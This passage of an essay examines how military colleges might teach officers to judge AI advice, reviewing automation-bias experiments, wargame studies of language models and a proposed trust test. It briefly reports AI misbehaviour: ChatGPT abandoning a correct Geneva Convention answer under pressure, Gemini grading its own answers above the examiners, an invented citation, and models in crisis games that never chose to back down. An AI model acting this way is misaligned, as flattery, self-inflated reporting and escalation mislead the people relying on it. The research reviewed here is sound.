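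Joyce argues more broadly that the Army should test AI on grading before trusting it in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. In both cases, a person receives a recommendation, questions it and makes the final decision. Joyce accepts that war is far more chaotic than a classroom. An enemy will also work hard to deceive the system, while few students will. Most of the practice would go to instructors, who need it least in battle. Students could get practice too if they marked anonymous essays alongside Athena and had to defend each grade they changed.

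Small Wars Journal reports that a separate grading aid called GARF helped instructors in two courses grade 57% more work than their average over the previous five months, despite a staff shortage. Instructors mark more than 19,200 essays a year across the resident and distance courses, so it could save them a lot of time, though this is useful only if the grades and comments remain as good.

### Should students learn to work without it?

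In April 2025, James Lacey, who teaches at the Marine Corps War College, started the liveliest dispute with an article in War on the Rocks that urged schools to embrace AI. That November, he went further in *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), proposing that AI systems teach the basics of each course for two hours on several mornings a week. Students could advance only after showing basic proficiency. They would spend the rest of the day on wargames, case studies, planning and research, with teachers coaching them. Lacey thinks the colleges could then teach more students with fewer professors.

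Lacey had given his own students about four hours of instruction on AI at the start of the year. They were soon using it to summarise readings, argue against their own views and rehearse negotiations with an imitation of Henry Kissinger. One student built a chain of AI agents that followed the news and suggested changes to national strategy, and imitations of the president and two cabinet members then criticised the suggestions. Several students told Lacey that AI had improved their critical thinking. But they were answering a teacher known for his enthusiasm for AI, and people are poor judges of whether their own thinking has improved.

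Lacey also cites a private school in Texas and a Harvard study in which physics students learned more from an AI tutor in less time. Both are reasons to try his plan, especially for material with clear answers, such as the range of a missile or the steps of a planning process. They are weaker evidence that it would work in a seminar on whether to widen a war.

Matthew Woessner, a dean at the National Defense University, wants a "middle way". In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom* (2025), he accepts that students will use AI and need to learn it. But he wants them to show regularly, through oral exams, handwritten exams and class discussion, that they can read, write, research and reason without it. He compares this to teaching children arithmetic before giving them calculators. Lacey replied that war college students are about 40, already know how to read and write,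 and are well aware that AI makes mistakes. In *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education* (2026), Woessner answered that teachers still have to make sure AI doesn't replace students' progress in those skills.

Lacey is probably right that most officers know AI can be wrong, but this general knowledge doesn't help them find a specific mistake in a document. In Aich's account, weaker planners missed errors even though finding them was part of the work. At the Army War College, Woessner noticed that students who readily challenged their classmates deferred to AI on controversial questions.

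One of Woessner's own examples also shows a different danger, that a confident officer can push a model into agreeing with him and then mistake its agreement for support. He argued with ChatGPT about whether a country must keep to the Geneva Convention when its enemy commits atrocities. ChatGPT said yes, but eventually changed its answer under his questioning. He presents this as a model correcting a false claim. But the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids reprisals against the people it protects, so ChatGPT's first answer was closer to the usual reading of the law.

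Augier and Porchia's *AI in Military Education* borrows three terms from medicine that help settle part of the dispute. "Never-skilling" means relying on AI before learning a skill, "mis-skilling" means learning to do something wrongly from AI, and "deskilling" means losing a skill through disuse. A lieutenant who has never written an operations order is at risk of never-skilling, while Lacey's students, who have written for twenty years, are more at risk of deskilling. This suggests that junior schools should teach a skill before allowing AI to help with it, as Aich's school did with planning. War colleges could allow AI much earlier and check occasionally that students can still manage without it.

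Augier and Porchia would allow AI in the classroom, but they worry about "cognitive offloading", in which students hand their thinking to a machine and learn less. They want teachers to design lessons that keep students mentally active. A teacher could ask students to write their own plan before seeing the AI's, then explain every change they make to it.

Another article in War on the Rocks adds a military reason for working without AI: jamming could cut off AI tools just when a force needs them most. The article also argues against Jensen's idea of turning schools into small, elite "battle labs" for AI, because these would leave the wider force unprepared.

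### What would the schools give up?

Tracy and Jensen argue that schools should teach more technical and classified material while keeping history, ethics and strategy. Ferguson and Rogers (2026), in *School of War or School of Battle?*, reply that unless students work longer hours, more time on technology leaves less for everything else. They would accept changes to how schools teach tactics and operations, but not at the expense of history and strategy.

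Ferguson and Rogers cite Jan Bloch, an analyst who declared in 1901 that new weapons had made military history useless. Bloch correctly predicted that modern firepower and trenches would prevent quick victories, partly because he had studied the American Civil War. But he also thought that no country could bear the cost of such a war for more than a few months. Ferguson and Rogers think a broader reading of history would have corrected him. Armies that took his advice might have fought better in 1914 but been even less prepared for the four years that followed.

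The example supports continuing to teach history, but it doesn't show how many hours of it a college should keep. Ferguson and Rogers also share Owens's concern about military success without political results, which would be a reason to teach more strategy. Tracy and Jensen could answer that an officer who doesn't know what a weapon can do will give poor strategic advice about using it. The two sides would agree more easily if Lacey were right that AI can teach the basics in much less time. A college could test his claim in one course by teaching some students his way and others in an ordinary seminar, then giving both groups the same exam without AI.

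*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes how the college gave its own oral exam to four commercial models in February and March 2026. Students normally answer three questions from a list of twelve and then defend their answers. Three panels of teachers questioned each model aloud in the same way and marked it on how well it combined ideas from the courses, thought strategically and communicated. Claude averaged an A, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok averaged a B-plus. None of the models had access to the course materials.

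Boyce and colleagues report that all four models passed based on their combined grades. But a student needs at least a B in every category, and ChatGPT received at least one B-minus. There were only eight examiners, and they knew they were questioning machines. Six of them rated the models as average or better compared with graduating students.

The models' success shows that a fluent, well-organised answer is weak evidence of judgment, and Boyce and colleagues say it does not show that the models have judgment. It doesn't undermine Woessner's case for oral exams, since a student alone in a room with three professors still has to know the material. ChatGPT invented a reference to the college's curriculum, and Gemini confused an Army concept with a joint one, then gave itself two As and an A-minus when the examiners gave it two Bs and a B-plus. The college could give students one of these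 transcripts and ask them to find the mistakes.

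## What is good judgment about AI, and can it be taught?

Officers need to recognize when an AI is right and the people are wrong, as well as find mistakes in its answers. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew rejected its identification under extreme stress. The Navy's own inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending.

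In 2003 Patriot missile crews made the opposite mistake, firing on friendly aircraft in two accidents and killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to a habit of relying on the automatic settings. A course that taught officers only to distrust machines might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*.

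### Six skills an instructor could observe

AI judgment is easier to teach if an instructor can see whether a student is using it. The table divides it into six skills.

| Skill | What an instructor could watch for |
|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | The officer gives AI work that the staff has time to check, and keeps decisions about aims and risk. |
| Reading uncertainty | The officer asks how often the system's alarms turn out to be right. |
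| Noticing unfamiliar conditions | The officer asks where the developers tested the system and what is different here. |
| Seeking independent evidence | The officer checks with a source that would be unlikely to make the same mistake. |
| Resisting time pressure | The officer works out how long the decision can wait, then uses that time. |
| Keeping responsibility clear | The officer can name who chose the settings, who checked the output and who approved the action. |

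To decide which tasks to give AI, the Modern War Institute at West Point starts from Army planning doctrine. The commander frames the problem, defines the aim and accepts the risk, while the staff updates estimates and compares options. AI can help with the staff's part. This is a sensible starting point, though a comparison of options can easily settle the commander's choice in advance. Officers also have to keep revising their idea of what AI does well. Military Strategy Magazine reported that in trials at the Army War College, language models were weak at calculation, geography and long-term memory. Newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses, so an officer should test AI on a task before relying on an old list.

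Time pressure can come from the AI itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that targeting systems increase both how many targets a force can attack and how fast it can attack them. A careful officer who spends ten minutes on each target will fall behind if the list doubles. It is then up to the commander whether to slow the flow of targets or add people to review them.

The commander may also have made the most important choice before anyone looks at a screen. Early reports about Lavender, a system that suggested targets to Israeli forces in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to review each one. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If so, blaming the operator for a bad strike would overlook the commander who set the standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown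 University, recommends that units appoint an officer to record AI flaws and users' mistakes, much as units already record accidents.

### A detector that finds 95% of launchers

Suppose a detector searches images of an area that contains 1,000 objects, 20 of which are missile launchers. It finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects. (These numbers are invented.)

true alarms = 95% of 20 = 19

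false alarms = 5% of 980 = 49

share of alarms that are right = 19 ÷ (19 + 49) = 28%

Most of the alarms are false because ordinary objects far outnumber launchers. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were launchers, about 83% of the same detector's alarms would be right. An officer who has heard that the system is "95% accurate" may assume that each alarm is 95% likely to be right.

In this example, the force now moves to new terrain, where the detector still finds 95% of launchers but rocks and farm buildings double its false-alarm rate to 10%. The last row of the table adds a second, independent check, such as a drone flight, that confirms 90% of real launchers and wrongly confirms 10% of other objects.

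| | Familiar terrain | New terrain |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 19 | 19 |
| False alarms | 49 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 28% | 16% |
| Wrong objects hit for each launcher, if the force attacks every alarm | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Time for one drone to check every alarm, at ten minutes each | 11.3 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Share that are right after the second check | 78% | 64% |

Given these figures, the commander shouldn't attack on the detector's alarm alone in either terrain, unless a wrong strike would do little harm and a launcher is about to fire. The new terrain calls for more drones or a shorter list of places to search. Near a village, a commander who would accept a 78% chance of hitting a launcher might refuse at 64% and ask for a third source. The detector is much more useful for ruling objects out. In familiar terrain, only one of the 932 objects it doesn't flag is a launcher,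 so the staff can spend its time elsewhere.

People in the field would see 117 alarms instead of 68, but not the change in the false-alarm rate behind the increase. An officer who still assumed the old error rates would calculate that the area held about 74 launchers, and might move troops to meet a threat that doesn't exist. Checking a random sample of the alarms would reveal the problem before the staff passed that estimate on.

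The second check helps only if it doesn't share the detector's weaknesses. Another program trained on similar images might mistake the same farm buildings for launchers. If it confirmed all 49 false alarms in familiar terrain, only about 26% of the confirmed alarms would be right, and the officer would probably feel more certain. A commander can ask about all this without knowing how to build the system, as with the wartime convoy figures.

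### How people respond to machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on such advice in a military task. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

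People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. If they are right, a 90-minute introduction to AI could leave an officer worse at judging it than no introduction.

However, the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and people who already knew a lot may have differed from the rest in other ways. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the top of the curve is uncertain. Changing an answer is also sensible when the advice is good. The experiment gives a reason to worry about short courses, but it doesn't show what a short course would do.

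Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the source of the advice as well tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. The young civilians responded about equally to both descriptions.

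This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove West Point's training was the reason. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52%, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice. The difference in how the groups responded to advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups took the test three years apart, and West Point selects its students carefully.

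Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting correct advice, rejecting it in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. Both figures are probably too high, because the "rejections" seem to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, which is about as many as they would have had with any AI advice in the easier rounds (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 of the conditions ≈ 524). The experiment is therefore much better evidence about over-trust than about under-trust.

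Other military research has found that under-trust is a serious problem. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a realistic copy of a targeting system. The participants were strongly averse to its advice, especially when a strike might harm many civilians, but features that explained the advice reduced this aversion. The Australian Army Research Centre, which watched people make moral choices in realistic simulations, also warns that users may disregard an AI's information entirely. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether people under observation behave as they would in a war, which is a reasonable doubt about all these experiments.

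Explanations don't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. With the plainest advice, people followed 67.8% of its correct suggestions and overrode 43.8% of its wrong ones. With the richest advice, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. The drop in overrides was too uncertain to count as a real effect, but richer advice didn't help people catch errors.

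Taken at face value, these percentages mean that the richer advice raised the share of good responses from about 62% to 67%, because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been wrong half the time, the share would have been about 56% with either version. An explanation that helps in familiar terrain could therefore provide no benefit where the system makes more mistakes.

### What officers say and what experts do

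For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 how far they would trust various AI systems. Each officer rated nine imaginary cases, in which Lushenko randomly varied features such as accuracy, human control and civilian casualties. He converted the ratings from a five-point scale to a scale from 0 to 1, so a one-point difference became 0.25.

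Civilian casualties affected trust the most, with the highest level lowering it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared control, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Whether the AI was on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did whether China or Russia also had it.

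The officers' priorities seem sensible, and they were far from hostile to AI. Average trust for many of the features was around 0.65, above the midpoint, although the earlier *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) emphasised service members' doubts about working with machines. One officer said of strike systems, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy." The launcher detector comes close to that standard, yet most of its alarms are false, and a survey of trust can't show whether the officer would notice this.

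In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 experts with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Each team had to recommend rules for a new AI weapon. The researchers told each team, at random, that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew had received more or less training. Neither accuracy nor training made a statistically clear difference to what the teams chose.

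With only about 24 teams on each side, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Lushenko's officers were also different people doing a different task. But people who say accuracy matters may still ignore it when managing a crisis, so a test of AI judgment should record decisions as well as opinions.

The same wargame compared the experts with three older language models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The two later models were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for targeting. When a model played a whole team, the simulated members rarely disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no clear difference to the result. An officer who asked one of these models to imitate a staff with differing views would have got several opinions that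 were not really independent.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had more recent models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Newer models have since replaced these too. Only models played, so the game doesn't show whether human leaders would have behaved better in the same crisis. A planner can still learn from both studies to ask a model specifically for ways to back down and to have people judge them.

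### Does training improve decisions?

Some of the most useful evidence comes from doctors, because researchers have tested them with deliberate errors in AI advice. In 2025 the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six invented cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

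Doctors who got advice without the planted errors scored 84.9% on average, and those who got the errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, and probably larger on the three affected cases. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. But the doctors still had a serious weakness after training that lasted almost twice as long as the AI module at the School of Advanced Military Studies.

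Telling the doctors to ignore AI would also have hurt their performance. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports on a trial of 58 doctors with the same length of training. Those who used GPT-4o scored 71%, compared with 43% for those who used ordinary online sources.

Some training mainly changes how people see their own abilities. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people played the part of a language model being trained. Afterwards, these 141 people rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in a comparison group. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. The higher self-ratings may reflect real learning, but a college that relied on them couldn't tell skill from confidence.

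In Orchinik and Rand's (2026) *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans talked to a model that was trying to change their political views. A brief warning that models can persuade people and present facts selectively cut the change in views by about 48%, without significantly reducing general trust in AI. This is a large effect for very little teaching time. But resisting persuasion is useful only when the AI is misleading. A commander who resisted a correct warning from an AI about an ambush would be worse off.

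Showing people an AI tool's errors has a similar limitation. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who saw the tool make more errors were less willing to pay for it, but whether the errors were on easy or difficult tasks made no consistent difference. They had become more cautious in general, but they may not have learned which tasks not to give it.

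Knowing the subject helps somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with other adults on teaching decisions. When the AI supplied a wrong label, the tutors gave wrong answers 66% of the time and the others 75.5%. When it supplied written reasoning instead, the two groups did not differ significantly. Aich's Marine captains fit the first result, since the better planners caught more of the AI's mistakes. A persuasive explanation may still mislead an expert, so colleges should teach planning thoroughly and give students practice with advice that sounds good but is wrong.

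So training can change how much people trust AI, but the evidence that it helps them tell when to trust it is much weaker. None of these experiments randomly gave AI training to some officers and then measured both over-trust and under-trust. The cadet study is the closest to such an experiment in subject, and the trial of doctors is the closest in method.

### Do the effects last?

People can give better answers with AI's help without learning to give better answers on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether information was true. Talking to a chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed. But when they judged new items alone later in the same session, their accuracy fell from week to week. It recovered somewhat between sessions, but they gained no lasting skill.

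How people use AI probably matters more than how often they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help stopped. Their later performance depended more closely on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how many times they had asked. The weakest solvers may have asked most, so this result doesn't prove that asking caused the decline. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software engineers. Those with AI help didn't save much time, and they understood the code less well and were worse at finding faults in it, especially if they used the AI passively.

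The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy. After hospitals introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancer, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the study included only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' skill did not fall significantly. Officers shouldn't conclude that AI will ruin a planner's abilities, but a college that introduces AI ought to check whether its students' planning skills decline.

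Teaching may limit the damage. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they got feedback on how they were using it. A planning instructor could give such feedback by reviewing a student's whole exchange with the assistant and pointing out where the student stopped thinking. It is still unclear whether a habit learned this way would survive a year in a busy headquarters, or whether an officer who learned to question a supply plan would also question a list of targets.

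### A test that a staff college could run

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at Leavenworth that has some of what a test needs. Fourteen students analysed a mission in the usual way in about five hours, while two students with AI agents did it in two hours. The AI team's briefing was rated "60%" equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that needed maps and graphics. The rating measures resemblance, so a better AI briefing would have lost marks for differing from the human one. The article doesn't mention planted errors or scorers who didn't know which team had used AI.

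A fuller test could use 24 seminars of 16 students. The college would put the seminars into eight sets of three, matching them on planning grades, military branch and experience with AI, and then assign the three courses at random within each set. All the courses would take the same number of hours:

- In one seminar, students would practise the six skills, receive wrong and right advice, and get feedback on what they did with it.
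- In another, they would learn to use the same AI tools in the ordinary way.
- The last would spend the time planning without AI, and take its AI lessons after the first test.

Every student would then play the same two-day wargame individually and make 24 decisions with AI advice. It could be part of the standard wargames that the colleges must develop by May 2027. The designers would write the advice beforehand so that every student saw the same words. Twelve pieces of advice would be right and look right. Six would be wrong but convincing. For example, the AI might recommend a fast supply route over a bridge that an engineer has warned, deep in an annex, is too weak. The other six would be right but look wrong. For example, the AI might advise keeping the reserve out of the heaviest fighting because three separate reports suggest that the attack there is a feint.

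Experienced umpires would agree on the better choice in advance, using only information that students could find, and would not know which course each student had taken. Students would know that the AI could be wrong, but not how often, because people who expect a trick in every message behave differently from people at work. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that users more often trust a system too much when it is always highly accurate, so the test should include long stretches of good advice.

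Before seeing the advice, each student would record a decision and how confident they were. They would do so again afterwards. The college could then calculate two scores:

over-trust = right first decisions that a student changed to follow wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

under-trust = wrong first decisions that a student kept despite right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

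These scores leave out cases in which the student and the AI already agreed, which avoids the problem in the cadet study. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk et al., 2026) also compares people's answers and the AI's advice separately with expert rankings, so that bad advice isn't mistaken for a bad decision.

The college needs both scores because a single total can mislead. In an invented example, a student disagrees with the AI ten times, and the AI is wrong in four of those cases.

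| Student | Wrong advice followed (of 4) | Right advice rejected (of 6) | Good final decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI every time | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Usually distrusts the AI | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Tells good advice from bad | 1 | 1 | 8 |

A course that turned the student in the top row into the one in the middle row would cut over-trust by three quarters but make their decisions slightly worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, finds that they have somewhat neglected under-trust and changes over time. The college should also weigh over-trust and under-trust by their consequences, since striking a farm building is a very different mistake from delaying a fuel convoy.

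The game could also test the separate skills. The designers could give students two minutes for some decisions and fifteen for others, move the launcher detector from desert to forest halfway through, and record which reports each student opened before deciding. At the end, students would write down who had set the detector's threshold and who had approved each strike. If a course raised students' confidence but left both trust scores unchanged, the college would know that the course had mainly taught confidence.

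Half a day of planning without AI would check for lost skills. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect to measure:

skill effect = unaided performance after using AI − what unaided performance would have been without ever using it

A negative result means people lost skill. Nobody can observe the same student planning both with and without AI, so the seminars that planned without it would serve as the comparison group.

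A year later, the college would test the officers again in their new jobs, using a different AI model and a different task to see whether their skills transfer. If the first game was mostly about targets, the second could be about medical evacuation. The college would have to arrange time for the test with the officers' units before the officers left the college. Otherwise, mainly the keenest officers would take part, and the results would look too good.

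Even a well-run test would leave important questions open. With 128 students in each type of course, it would probably detect a difference of about 15 percentage points in over-trust, but it could easily miss a smaller one because students in the same seminar influence each other. Students from different seminars would also talk, which would make the courses look more alike. By the retest, the students who had planned without AI would have taken their AI lessons and probably used it at work, so the test could measure lost skill only in the short term. A test with six convincing errors also can't show how officers would handle a failure that happens once in 10,000 decisions.

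A classroom also can't reproduce exhaustion, fear, or an enemy who has spent months learning to fool the system. Individual scores wouldn't show how a whole headquarters behaves when its commander wants a quick answer and a junior officer has doubts. A major who did well in the retest would still be many years from commanding a division, which by then would use AI systems that nobody at the college had seen.
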